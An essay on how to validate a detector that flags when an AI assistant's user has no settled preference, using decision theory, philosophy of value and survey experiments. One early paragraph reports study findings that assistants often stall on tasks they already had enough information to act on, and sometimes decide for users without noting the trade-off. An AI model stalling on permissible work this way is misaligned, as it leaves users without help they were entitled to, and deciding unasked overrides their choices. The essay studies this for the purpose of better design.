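# How to validate a detector of indeterminate preferences without ground-truth labels

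## What the detector claims and why there are no labels to check it

An AI assistant that books, buys or fills in forms for someone has to estimate what that person prefers. Sometimes there is no preference to estimate, because the person's attitudes don't settle which of two options they prefer, or that the two are equally good. Economists and philosophers have studied this condition for decades, and we can call it an indeterminate preference. A detector of indeterminate preferences is a rule or model that flags the choices where someone has one.

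A user asks an assistant to arrange a care home for a parent. Two homes have a free room. Home A is nearer, so the user could visit more often, and home B is better staffed. The assistant could probably guess from old emails and chats which home the user would pick if pressed. The detector instead judges whether this user's preference between these two homes is settled at this moment. Some detectors give a score, and then somebody has to choose the cut-off. If the detector finds the preference settled, the assistant can pay the deposit. If it flags the preference as unsettled, the assistant will usually defer, which means setting out the trade-off and handing the decision back to the user.

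I say "usually" would be wrong to drop, because a flag does not always oblige the assistant to stop.

 

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an assistant should act if some action is acceptable under every preference the user might have, and otherwise ask. If a third home, C, were as near as A and as well staffed as B, the assistant could book C without resolving the user's indecision between A and B.

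Current assistants sometimes fail to act when they have enough information, and sometimes decide for the user when they shouldn't. In the tests by Li and colleagues, 303 of the 321 failed decisions by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came on tasks where the model already had enough to act on. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) covers twenty choices that depend on the user's own priorities, such as term or whole life insurance. With nothing relevant in memory, the assistants almost never decided for the user. After the experimenters planted a preference, a DeepSeek model named an option without mentioning the trade-off in 95% of answers and a Gemini model did so in 80%. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models written rankings of single items and asked about bundles that those rankings left unordered. The models nearly always ranked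 the bundles by their best item, even when that put a single item above a bundle of twenty.

### Preference, indifference and neither

A person strictly prefers A to B when they rank A above B. They are indifferent when the two are exactly tied, so any small improvement to A, such as a slightly larger room, would make them prefer A. Textbook decision theory assumes the completeness axiom, which says that for every pair of options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent. A person has incomplete preferences when, for at least one pair, they neither prefer one option nor are indifferent.

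Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, built a utility theory that does without the axiom. A set of utility functions, each an admissible way of valuing the options, replaces the usual single function. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, summarise the theory in one line. A person weakly prefers p to q (ranks it at least as high) if and only if

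E[u(p)] ≥ E[u(q)] for every u in U,

where U is the set of admissible utilities and E is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If the inequality holds for some members of U and reverses for others, the person cannot rank the pair. With a single function in U, the rule is ordinary expected utility.

Aumann's (1964) correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* withdrew one theorem as first stated and gave conditions under which it holds. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) then proved that, given a mild condition on the prizes, any preference over lotteries that meets the other standard axioms has such a set of utilities. The set is therefore a way of writing down incomplete preferences, and using it does not require assuming that the user has several utility functions in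 mind.

For the care homes the rule comes down to school algebra. Score A at 8 for nearness and 4 for staffing, and B at 5 and 8. Let w be the weight on nearness and 1 − w the weight on staffing:

value of A = 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w

value of B = 5w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 3w

A scores higher only if 4 + 4w > 8 − 3w, which means w > 4/7, or about 0.57. The user's preference depends on where their admissible weights lie relative to 4/7.

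| Admissible weights on nearness | Value of A | Value of B | The user's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 6.4 to 6.8 | 6.2 to 5.9 | A |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 5.2 to 6.0 | 7.1 to 6.5 | B |
| exactly 4/7 | 6.29 | 6.29 | indifferent |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 5.6 to 6.8 | 6.8 to 5.9 | indeterminate |

The model can also be used to design a detector. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, sketches an assistant that holds several reward models (functions that score options) with slightly different weights and treats a choice as hard when they don't all agree. If four reward models have the weights 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, two pick B and two pick A, so the detector raises a flag. If their weights are between 0.45 and 0.55, all four pick B, so the detector raises no flag and the deposit goes to B. The detector's accuracy depends on whether the spread of weights is really the user's, and Wang offers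 the design as a concept without testing it.

A spread of weights can also arise when the user has an exact weight, say 0.65, that the assistant does not know. An honest estimate of that weight could produce the same range, 0.4 to 0.7, and the same split among the assistant's reward models. One well-chosen question would reveal the exact weight, but a user with no exact weight would have no answer or would make one up. A detector of indeterminate preferences has to distinguish these two cases, which is probably the hardest part of its claim to check.

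### The empty column

Evaluators usually check a detector by comparing its outputs with ground-truth labels, which are records, made independently of the detector, of whether each preference was indeterminate.

| | Indeterminate | Settled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of indeterminate cases that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. If sensitivity is low, an assistant using the detector will pick care homes for people who had not made up their minds. Specificity is the share of settled cases that the detector leaves alone, here 810 of 900, or 90%. If specificity is low, the assistant will keep questioning people who know what they want. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 170, or 47%, and it depends heavily on how common indeterminacy is. Nielsen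 and Rigotti's subjects reported incompleteness in about 3% of comparisons. If only 30 of the 1,000 preferences here were indeterminate, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield 24 correct flags and 97 false ones, a precision of 20%.

Such a table summarizes a spreadsheet with one row per choice. One column records the detector's verdict, and another should record whether the person's preference is indeterminate. For real people, that second column is empty. Hosseini and colleagues can fill it in for their test questions because they wrote the preferences themselves. Without it, an evaluator knows only the totals on the right, 170 flagged choices and 830 unflagged ones. A detector that flagged 170 choices at random would produce the same totals but catch only about 17 of the 100 indeterminate cases.

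### Why nobody can fill it in

Watching what people choose does not help, because people who are forced to choose will pick something even if they have no determinate preference. The parent has to live somewhere, so the user picks A. Danan (2005) points out in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that whatever an indecisive person chooses from a pair, they could also have chosen with complete preferences. In Wang's example, a traveller picks Lisbon over Barcelona. The traveller may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after thinking it over, and the booking is the same in each case.

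Much of the preference data behind today's AI systems has this form. Developers show people two outputs, record the winner and train a reward model on the results. An early example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), let raters report that they could not compare two short video clips, but left those comparisons out of the database, although they were the nearest thing to labels for indeterminacy. The annotation rules in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reserve the answer "neither response is valid" for egregious failures and otherwise require a preference. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, voters can declare a tie, and the median tie rate across well-sampled pairs of models is 11.4%. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which reports that figure, drops the ties from its main analysis.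 Even if they were kept, ties would not distinguish indifference from indeterminacy.

Fitting a model to the choices loses more information. The standard Bradley-Terry model makes the probability of choosing A a function of the difference in utility between A and B. If our undecided user picks A half the time, the fitted difference is zero, as it would be for someone exactly indifferent. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, illustrate the two cases this conflates with a choice between saving one's mother and saving a thousand people, and a choice between an old sandwich and a plastic bag. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person who must choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the system learning from her,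 since she may choose differently next time. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, object to discarding incomparable cases, because they show where a person's objectives conflict. They propose recording four outcomes: better, worse, indifferent and incomparable.

Their proposal amounts to a free choice, in which people may decline to rank the options, and it clearly improves on forcing a ranking. But it relies on people to detect and report their own indeterminacy, and their answers are sometimes wrong. Some people are unaware of their indeterminacy. In Nielsen and Rigotti's study, 95% of subjects reversed at least one preference they had stated when they were free not to. Wang doubts that ordinary respondents can reliably tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. Someone who firmly prefers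 B may also say "I don't know" because they don't want to be the child who chose the more distant home.

Suppose people answer "I don't know" in 60 of the 100 indeterminate cases in the table and, wrongly, in 45 of the 900 settled ones. A perfect detector of indeterminacy scored against those answers would have a precision of 60% (60 of 100) and a sensitivity of 57% (60 of 105). A detector that perfectly predicted "I don't know" answers, rather than indeterminacy, would score 100% on both.

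Asking people for a preference can also create one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on the psychologist Paul Slovic's work on constructed preferences, rankings that people often assemble on the spot from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that uses such comparisons.) Some answers are non-attitudes, given by people who have no opinion. One annotator, for example, scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

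How a question is asked can change the answers a lot. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) reviews an experiment on two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. Of 104 people who chose directly, 48% took the full clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and only 12% gave answers that implied a preference for the full clean-up. The result shows that the procedure helps to produce the answer, but it does not identify any individual who lacked a preference, because the two groups were separate. Some people may have had a settled view that one of the procedures distorted.

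In the care home example, a long conversation about visiting might leave the user with a real preference for A. The label "settled" would then be true of the user at the end of the conversation but not at the start, when the detector was run. Defining a preference as whatever a person picks under one fixed procedure would avoid this problem and give every choice a label, but then no preference could count as indeterminate.

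### Validity without a criterion

Psychologists had the same problem measuring anxiety and intelligence, and their terms apply here. A measure is reliable if it gives the same reading when nothing relevant has changed. Reliability is easy to achieve, since even a detector that flagged every message containing the word "parent" would have it. Criterion validity is agreement with an independent measure of the thing itself. For a detector of indeterminate preferences, that measure would be the ground-truth labels, which we don't have.

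Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, pointed out that the criterion used to check a test may be no better than the test. In their example, a psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as compulsively rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. A test that disagreed with that rating might well be the better measure. Similarly, an answer of "I don't know" may be no better a measure of indeterminate preferences than the detector it would be used to check.

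Cronbach and Meehl turn to construct validity when no criterion is fully adequate. The investigator starts from a theory of the attribute, works out how a measure of it should behave, and checks whether the test behaves that way. In their illustration, a supposed test of anxiety correlates 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by people who know the subjects and 0.68 with another anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class or vocational aims, which matters as much as the positive results because it counts against the rival idea that the test measures academic ambition.

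A poor criterion can still be a place to start. Cronbach and Meehl observe that people first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the sense of touch, and later trusted thermometers over touch because their readings were more regular and fitted a theory of heat. People's reports of being undecided could serve as a similar starting point for the detector. But when two measures that should agree do not, the fault may lie in either measure or in the theory that predicted the agreement, and the disagreement alone does not show which.

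## What the missing label would say

Even an evaluator who could look into the mind of the user choosing between the two care homes would need to know which label to assign. The user hesitates, points out that A is nearer and B is better staffed, and does not choose. At least seven conditions could produce that hesitation, and only some of them are indeterminate preferences.

### Seven conditions behind one hesitation

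The user may simply be indifferent, with a weight of exactly 4/7 on nearness, and tossing a coin would then cost nothing.

Or the homes may be strictly incomparable for this user, meaning that no positive relation holds between them. Messerli and Reuter (2017) explain in *Hard Cases of Comparison* that, on this view, no improvement to one option, however large, can make the pair comparable. In *Value Incommensurability*, a 2022 collection of essays, Andersson and Herlitz describe one source of incomparability proposed by the philosopher Joseph Raz. Some relationships consist partly in refusing certain exchanges, such as money for time with one's spouse. A user who felt that way about visiting a parent might refuse to weigh visits against nurses.

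Ruth Chang, in a chapter of the same collection, holds that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equal, a fourth relation she calls parity. Options on a par differ in kind but are in the same neighbourhood of value, as two good careers might be. In her best-known argument for parity, home A is moved further away in ten-minute steps until it is four hours away and plainly worse than B, and therefore comparable with it. Chang thinks a small change in a single respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable or the reverse, so the original A must have been comparable with B too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with", and that similar steps would "prove" that one grain of sand makes a heap.

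Derek Parfit and James Griffin describe something close to parity, usually called rough equality. A novelist and a poet may be roughly equal in merit although neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Parfit considered this an imprecise version of an ordinary relation, whereas Chang thinks parity is a separate relation. The difference hardly matters for a detector, because on either account a big enough improvement to A should make it better than B. The sets of weights from the previous section behave the same way. If the user's admissible weights run from 0.4 to 0.7, raising both of A's scores by more than 1.2 makes A the winner at every weight. The set-of-weights model therefore fits parity or rough equality better than strict incomparability.

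John Broome thinks that all these cases are vagueness. When a reddish orange is compared with colours running from pure red to bluish purple, the reds are definitely redder than the orange and the purples definitely are not, but for some colours in between there is no definite answer. Broome analyses this with sharpenings, which are acceptable ways of making a vague word precise. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. For the care homes, each weight from 0.4 to 0.7 can be treated as one sharpening of "prefers". It is then definitely true that the user prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent, although none of the three is definitely true. The numbers are the same as for incomplete preferences, but "the user prefers A" is neither true nor false under vagueness, whereas it is false under incompleteness.

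In the two remaining conditions, the user does have a preference. In the first, the preference is settled but the user doesn't know about it. Their weight might be 0.65, which favours A, but they have never had to work that out. In the second, the preference is weak and obscured by noise. With a weight of 0.55, the user prefers B by 6.35 to 6.20, and a bad night's sleep or a friendly receptionist is enough to hide a gap that small.

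Chang and Broome write mainly about which option is better, whereas the label concerns what one person prefers. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, whose view Andersson and Herlitz summarise, defines two options as on a par when it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. The two homes could be on a par in that sense while this particular user firmly prefers B. So even a convincing argument that nearness and staffing are on a par would not establish the label for any particular person.

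### The small-improvement argument

The usual way to rule out indifference is the small-improvement argument. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, traces it to a 1974 paper by Ronald de Sousa about someone who can't choose between keeping their virtue and taking $1,000, and still can't when the offer rises to $1,500. For the care homes, let A+ be home A with a slightly better bus connection and a little more staff time, which adds 0.2 to each of its scores. The argument has four premises.

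1. The user does not prefer A to B, and does not prefer B to A.
2. The user prefers A+ to A.
3. The user does not prefer A+ to B.
4. If the user prefers A+ to A, and A and B are tied, then the user prefers A+ to B.

Suppose A and B were tied. Then, by premises 2 and 4, the user would prefer A+ to B, which contradicts premise 3. So A and B were not tied. By premise 1, the user doesn't prefer either one to the other, so the user's preferences are incomplete.

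The weights show how all four premises can be true together. The improved home is worth

value of A+ = 8.2w + 4.2(1 − w) = 4.2 + 4w

and B is still worth 8 − 3w. A+ therefore scores higher when w > 3.8/7, or about 0.54. The improvement has moved the cut-off from 0.57 to 0.54, which is still well inside the range from 0.4 to 0.7. At a weight of 0.4, B beats A+ by 6.8 to 5.8, and at 0.7, A+ beats B by 7.0 to 5.9. Meanwhile A+ beats A by 0.2 at every weight. An indifferent user, whose only weight is 4/7, would behave differently, because for them A+ wins by 6.49 to 6.29.

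Messerli and Reuter's example of an easy case is a choice between two equally appealing law firms, where two extra days of holiday at one of them should decide the matter. The same two days would not settle a hard case, such as the choice between a career in law and a career in art. When Messerli and Reuter presented participants with such improvements, a significant majority responded to the hard cases as the premises describe.

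*Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) shows that the change does not have to be an improvement. The reasoning also works if A gets slightly worse and the user still does not prefer B, or if the change is one the user doesn't care about, such as a room across the corridor. If the user is indifferent between the two rooms but ranks only one of them against B, then A and B were not tied. Each version relies on its own form of transitivity, the requirement that preferences and ties carry over from one pair to the next.

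### No preference, or none that comes to mind

Premises 1 and 3 state that the user lacks a preference, but the user can notice only that no preference comes to mind, which is a weaker claim. A user might have an exact weight without knowing it, and consider every value between 0.4 and 0.7 equally likely. The chance that they prefer A to B would then be 43%, and the chance that they prefer A+ to B would be 52%. They would be unsure both times and could see that A+ is better than A, so their answers would look just like those of someone with no preference. Yet premise 1 or premise 3 would be false of them, whatever their weight turned out to be.

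The thesis *Essays on value, preference and freedom* makes a related objection to the argument, which is that there may be reasons to believe each premise, but those reasons conflict, so nobody gets a reason to believe all of the premises together. For the unsure user, for example, "I don't prefer A to B" has a 57% chance of being true, "I don't prefer B to A" has a 43% chance, and "I don't prefer A+ to B" has a 48% chance, but the chance that all three are true is zero.

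According to Raleigh, Donald Regan would say that a rational person facing a hard choice can conclude only that they do not know how the options compare. They should never judge together that A is neither better nor worse than B, that A+ is better than A, and that A+ is still not better than B.

Andersson and Herlitz reply that hard comparisons do not seem to come from a lack of knowledge. Studying the options for longer, or asking friends and experts, would not settle whether music is a higher art than sculpture. This is a good reply if the worry is ignorance about the options, since a user could read every inspection report on both homes and still hesitate. But the reply is weaker if users may be ignorant about themselves. The same user might have a clear preference that they discover only after a month of driving across town to home B. Since the detector is meant to judge the user's preferences,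 Regan's reading is a serious alternative, and a single small improvement can't rule it out.

Noise produces the same pattern. The user with a weight of 0.55 actually prefers B to A by 0.15 and, after the improvement, prefers A+ to B by 0.05. Both gaps are so small that the user may well report no preference either time. A larger improvement would help distinguish this from indeterminacy, because a faint preference should become obvious well before A gains 1.2 points.

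Large improvements are also hard to interpret. Messerli and Reuter point out that someone offered thirty extra days of holiday with the legal career may take it because they want the holiday, and may never have compared law with art. If so, they argue, people who care more about holidays should need fewer extra days before they choose law. If the two careers are roughly comparable, the number of days needed should depend little on how much someone cares about them.

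### Can vagueness explain everything?

In *The small improvement argument*, Espinoza (2008) objects instead that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness in "better than", "worse than" and "equally as good as". If Broome is right about our user, premise 1 is not true, because "The user does not prefer A" holds on some sharpenings and fails on others.

But a weaker argument, with "determinately" added to each premise, survives this objection. The user does not determinately prefer either A or B to the other, determinately prefers A+ to A, and does not determinately prefer A+ to B. If A and B were determinately tied, they would tie on every sharpening. A+ would then beat B on every sharpening, so the user would determinately prefer A+ to B, contradicting the third premise. So A and B are not determinately tied. This justifies a flag, but the evaluator can't tell from it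 whether the homes are incomparable or the user is a borderline case.

Broome once had an argument that would have decided the question in favour of vagueness. Elson sets it out with jobs in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, and it also applies to the homes. Suppose that as A improves bit by bit, it passes through a band of versions that the user definitely neither prefers to B, ranks below B, nor rates equal to B. The top edge of this band would surely be blurred. For a version of A on that edge, it is false that the user prefers B to it, but not false that the user prefers it to B. Under Broome's collapsing principle, an option with this kind of advantage is simply the preferred one, so the edge is sharp after all. Since it is hard to believe that preferences have perfectly sharp edges, Broome concluded that there is no such band.

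The collapsing principle has not held up well. Elson compares a set of ten tall men with a second set containing ten tall men and one man who is borderline tall. It is false that the first set has more tall men, and not false that the second does. By the principle, the second set does have more, so the borderline man is tall. Elson then compares the second set with a third set of eleven tall men. By the same reasoning, the third set has more tall men, so the borderline man is not tall, and the principle has produced a contradiction from an ordinary borderline case.

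Broome now accepts that the principle is not always true, though he thinks it may hold in common cases. Herlitz and Andersson (2018) proposed a weaker version to avoid the counterexamples, but Broome sees no reason to accept it once the original is abandoned. He relies instead on two other considerations, one of which is that the case for A should get stronger as A improves. Vagueness allows for this, since A+ beats B at every weight at which A does and at some others. If the homes are simply incomparable, A+ has the same standing against B as A does.

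His other consideration is about successive choices. On Monday the user turns down B and picks A. On Tuesday A's room is still free, B has become slightly worse, and the user switches to the worse B. They end up with something worse than the B they could have had on Monday. Broome thinks one of the two choices must have been wrong, even if there is no way to say which, because no sharpening supports both. Chang thinks neither need be a mistake. In her view, people are entitled to change direction at hard choices, even at some loss, and an account that rules this out is wrong about what such choices are for.

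She also argues that a stipulation settles vague cases but not hard ones. We can stipulate that a borderline bald man counts as bald, and no question remains, but if the user stipulates that B is better, how the homes compare is still an open question. That seems right about the care homes, and it counts against treating the user's difficulty as a matter of where to draw a line. It is less clear that it counts against vagueness in what the user prefers, because someone who says "all right, B" has sometimes made up their mind by saying it.

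### Giving up transitivity instead

Premise 4 gets the least attention, and Raleigh's paper is about what happens if we drop it. If we keep the first three premises and assume that preferences are complete, a user who prefers neither A nor B must be indifferent between them. But the user prefers A+ to A and does not prefer A+ to B, so their preferences are not transitive. The answers that seemed to prove incompleteness prove intransitivity if we assume completeness, and they give us no reason to favour either conclusion.

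A user could easily notice that A+ is better than A, because the two are identical apart from the bus and the staffing, but overlook such a small advantage when comparing A+ with B, a quite different home. They would then treat A+ and B as equals, just as they treated A and B.

Resolving this requires evidence from outside the argument, and both sides have plenty. The standard defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades in which someone with cyclic preferences pays at each step and ends up where they started. Defenders of intransitive preferences answer that a person who sees the trap coming can refuse to trade. Completeness also has defenders, including philosophers who argue from how comparative words work in English. Raleigh weakly favours keeping transitivity, and quotes Aumann's remark that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory.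 Keeping transitivity is a reasonable choice, but for validation it is an assumption that the user's three answers do not support.

Van Hees and colleagues treat the argument as an inference by an outside observer who, like a detector, sees some of a person's rankings and has to work out the rest. They prove that the observer can never rule out a complete ranking if the only requirement is that the ranking contain no cycles of strict preference.

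A stronger requirement, called Suzumura consistency, forbids any chain in which each option is at least as good as the next while the last is strictly preferred to the first. If the user meets it, at least one pair among A, A+ and B must be unranked. But that may not be the pair the assistant asked about, since the user could be indifferent between A and B and have no ranking of A+ against B. This doesn't matter to a philosopher who only wants to show that incomplete preferences exist, but it matters to an evaluator labelling the choice between A and B, because the correct label for that pair would then be "settled".

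### What each account does to the label

| The user's condition | Correct label for A against B | What would help the user |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | settled | taking either home |
| Strict incomparability | indeterminate | a way to decide without a ranking |
| Parity or rough equality | indeterminate | committing to one home, or a much better offer |
| Vagueness | indeterminate in clear cases, no correct label in borderline ones | a choice that some sharpening supports |
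| Unknown preference | settled | finding out what the preference is |
| Weak preference with noise | settled | going with the slight preference |

The row for vagueness is the hardest to score. Preferences shade gradually from settled to indeterminate because the range of admissible weights has no sharp ends. If a user's weights run from 0.4 to somewhere around 0.57, there may be no fact about whether any of them favours A. An evaluator who can only record "settled" or "indeterminate" has to invent an answer for such cases, and the invented answers can change the results a lot. Suppose that of 1,000 choices, 60 are clearly indeterminate, 840 are clearly settled and 100 are borderline, and that the detector flags 50 of the clearly indeterminate choices and 40 of the borderline ones. Sensitivity is 83% (50 of 60) if the evaluator counts borderline cases as settled, but 56% (90 of 160) if they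 are counted as indeterminate. Neither figure is the true one, so an honest evaluator would report the borderline cases separately.

Some philosophers of vagueness, known as epistemicists, would disagree. They think every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover. On their view, each borderline choice has a correct label, but no evaluator could ever learn it. The practical advice would be much the same if they were right.

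The unknown-preference account changes the score in another way. In the earlier example, 80 of the detector's 170 flags were correct. Suppose that 50 of those 80 users had a settled preference they had not yet discovered. Precision then drops from 47% to 18%, although neither the detector nor the users have changed. Many of those 50 flags might still be useful. The assistant could suggest a trial week of the drive to home B, or ask which home the user would be more upset to lose. But telling these users that there was no answer to find would mislead them. If the homes are instead on a par, searching for a hidden answer would waste the user's time. Chang thinks that in such cases people can commit to an option and so create a reason for choosing it. The user might decide to be the child who visits every day, which would make A the better home for them.

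A user who slightly prefers B may waver between answers because of noise. This user does have a preference, so a detector that flags every wavering answer will produce a false alarm each time. Distinguishing this user from an undecided one takes more than one answer, and usually a statistical model of noisy choices.

An evaluator who reports that a detector is 80% sensitive therefore has to say which account of indeterminacy the figure depends on. In the care home example, the evaluator might claim that the detector finds pairs of homes the user does not rank, assuming that the user's preferences are transitive and that a user who answers "I can't say" does not have a preference they have yet to discover. Readers who doubt either assumption then know what to test.

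## Pairs built to be comparable or incomparable

An evaluator who has no labels for real choices can write pairs of options whose labels seem obvious. The detector should flag a set of pairs written to be incomparable and should not flag a set written to be comparable. Psychologists call this a known-groups test. If the detector flags far more pairs in the first set than in the second, the evaluator infers that the detector responds to indeterminacy.

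The inference holds only if people's preferences really are indeterminate in the first set and settled in the second, and the sets don't differ in some other way that the detector could be picking up. If the supposedly incomparable pairs had longer descriptions, for example, a detector that flagged long messages would pass.

Settled pairs are easy to write. The evaluator can offer home A against itself, which leaves the user indifferent, or against a home D that is both further away and worse staffed. If D scores 6 for nearness and 3 for staffing, A leads by 1 + w, which is positive for every weight w from 0 to 1, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the user's weights. The user might still prefer D for a reason the scores leave out, such as an old friend of the parent living there. Experimenters reduce that risk by using money, since nearly everyone prefers more of it.

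No such method exists for indeterminate pairs, because no choice of scores guarantees that a user's weights fall on both sides of the cut-off. The evaluator has to guess which scores will work, or make the choice difficult in some other way and hope that this produces indeterminacy.

### Gambles on the word of the day

Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment includes pairs of both kinds. They recruited 639 people online and showed them gambles whose payoff depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later was a verb. Participants compared 25 gambles with a fairly even one ($9 if not a verb, $11 if a verb) and the same 25 with a lopsided one ($14 and $2). They made these 50 comparisons twice, once as free choices and once as forced choices, in random order. In the free version they could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or answer "I don't know how I rank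 Gambles 1 and 2".

That last answer is the flag, so the detector here is the participant's own report. Someone testing an AI detector could give it the same pairs.

To encourage honest answers, economists normally pay participants according to the gamble they chose, but someone who answers "I don't know" has not chosen one. If the experimenters tossed a coin to decide, anyone who enjoys a coin toss would have a reason to give that answer. Nielsen and Rigotti instead paid people according to what their answers implied about a choice they had never faced. They told participants that an algorithm would learn from their rankings and ignore every comparison they marked "I don't know". Giving that answer therefore avoided the risk of misleading the algorithm with a guess. One version of the algorithm estimated each person's aversion to risk, and another built lists of better and worse gambles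 without assuming any formula for risk. Participants marked 2.7% of comparisons "I don't know" under the first version and 2.6% under the second.

Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that neither version makes honest answers optimal for every participant. They also showed 166 extra people the full details of the first algorithm. Of these, 31% used the flag at least once, compared with 41% of those who could choose whether to read the details. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071), but if it is real, a paragraph of instructions can change how readily people report indeterminacy.

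In the main experiment, participants flagged only about 3% of all comparisons, though 39% of them used the flag at least once. Those who used it did so 3.3 times in 50 comparisons on average, and the most frequent user did so 17 times. Each of the two reference gambles also appeared once against itself. In these pairs, 93% of participants ranked the two options equally, and fewer than 1% flagged the pair. The other 6% or so ranked a gamble above itself, which gives a rough estimate of how often people click carelessly.

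These are good results for settled pairs. It is harder to test whether people flag a pair when they should, because Nielsen and Rigotti say they could not induce incompleteness as easily as indifference. They tried to induce incompleteness in 200 new participants by replacing some payoffs with symbols. Participants knew that each symbol stood for an amount between $0 and $20, and that the same symbol always stood for the same amount.

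| Pair (payoff if not a verb, payoff if a verb) | Ranked one higher | Ranked the same | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ($14, x) and ($14, x) | 5% | 93% | 3% |
| ($14, x) and ($8, x) | 94% | 4% | 3% |
| ($14, x) and ($14, y) | 13% | 51% | 36% |
| First pair of garbled formulas | 46% | 6% | 48% |
| Second pair of garbled formulas | 39% | 11% | 51% |

The second row is the best-designed part of this test because it hides an amount, as the third row does, but the hidden amount cannot affect the ranking. Only 3% of people flagged that pair, so an unfamiliar symbol on the screen is not enough to produce flags. In the three pairs where the hidden amounts did matter, flags were at least twelve times as common, and 76% of the 200 participants flagged at least one pair.

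### What the hidden payoffs hide

The third row is nevertheless a strange example of an indeterminate preference. Almost everyone who saw ($14, x) and ($14, y) would have preferred the option with the larger second amount, so the choice was difficult only because they didn't know x and y.

Two care homes might be identical except for their fees, which are in sealed envelopes. The user prefers the cheaper home but doesn't know which one that is. A detector that flagged missing facts would score well on such pairs, and an assistant using it would then hand the decision back to the user when it should open the envelopes.

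"I don't know" may not be the best answer to the third row. Someone who has the same information about x and y can reasonably rank the gambles equally, and 51% did. Under a theory by the economist Truman Bewley, which Nielsen and Rigotti use, someone with imprecise beliefs about the amounts can reasonably leave the pair unranked. An evaluator who counts the 51% as missed cases is assuming Bewley's theory.

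The garbled formulas are worse. In the second of these pairs, both gambles pay $5 if the word is not a verb. If it is a verb, they pay

first gamble: 6 + 5x − 2(y + 1) = 4 + 5x − 2y

second gamble: 8 − y + 3x − (2 × 3) = 2 + 3x − y

and the first pays more by 2 + 2x − y. Nielsen and Rigotti had set x to 2 and y to 5, so the amounts were $4 and $3. The first gamble was better in one case and equal in the other, and with the numbers filled in, the pair would have belonged in the settled set. Participants did not know x and y, but one who did the algebra and thought every amount from $0 to $20 equally likely would have found the first gamble ahead by $12 on average whenever the word was a verb. This pair drew the most flags of all, 51%. Those people were probably telling the truth when they said they didn't know how they ranked the gambles. Their trouble was with the arithmetic, and a calculator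 would have helped.

Nielsen and Rigotti got better evidence by repeating the original experiment with about 300 new people and telling them the exact probability of the event, one third for one group and one half for the other. In this treatment, 37% of people used the flag at least once, compared with 39% in the original. Most of the original flags therefore did not come from ignorance of the odds, though some may have come from people who had an exact attitude to risk but had not worked it out. The comparison removes a rival explanation based on missing information, whereas the hidden payoffs introduce one. It also suggests that the added pairs are a poor model of the ordinary ones, since the flags they drew seem to have had a different cause.

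### One flag rate, two unknowns

Suppose that the hidden amounts did leave some participants with indeterminate preferences. A flag rate of 36% still would not reveal how sensitive the flag is. Let p be the share of people whose preference is indeterminate, s the sensitivity, and a the rate of false alarms among everyone else. Then

flag rate = s × p + a × (1 − p)

If a is 3%, as on the clear pairs, many combinations of s and p produce the observed 36%.

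| Share of people with an indeterminate preference | Sensitivity needed for a 36% flag rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 36% |
| 70% | 50% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 34% | 100% |

The flag could be missing almost two thirds of the cases or catching all of them. Recruiting more participants would make the 36% more precise but would not rule out any of the four rows. The 3% also comes from pairs that nobody could find confusing. If confusion made people with settled preferences flag 36% of the time, p could be zero.

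The same applies to an AI detector. If a developer reports that it flagged 36% of the pairs "designed to be incomparable", that figure is the left side of the equation, and calling it the sensitivity assumes that p is 100%.

### Careers, gyms and countries

Messerli and Reuter used a different kind of positive: pairs that philosophers regard as hard, with easy pairs of the same type for comparison. In the first study, 99 people compared a successful career as a lawyer with one as an artist, while 97 others compared two law firms. In the second, 105 people compared a weekly evening with friends and a weekly session of sport, while 104 others compared two gyms. Participants could answer that the first option was better, worse, or neither. Messerli and Reuter then improved one option slightly, by two days of holiday or by one dollar, and asked again. Finally, they asked participants to compare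 the improved option with the original.

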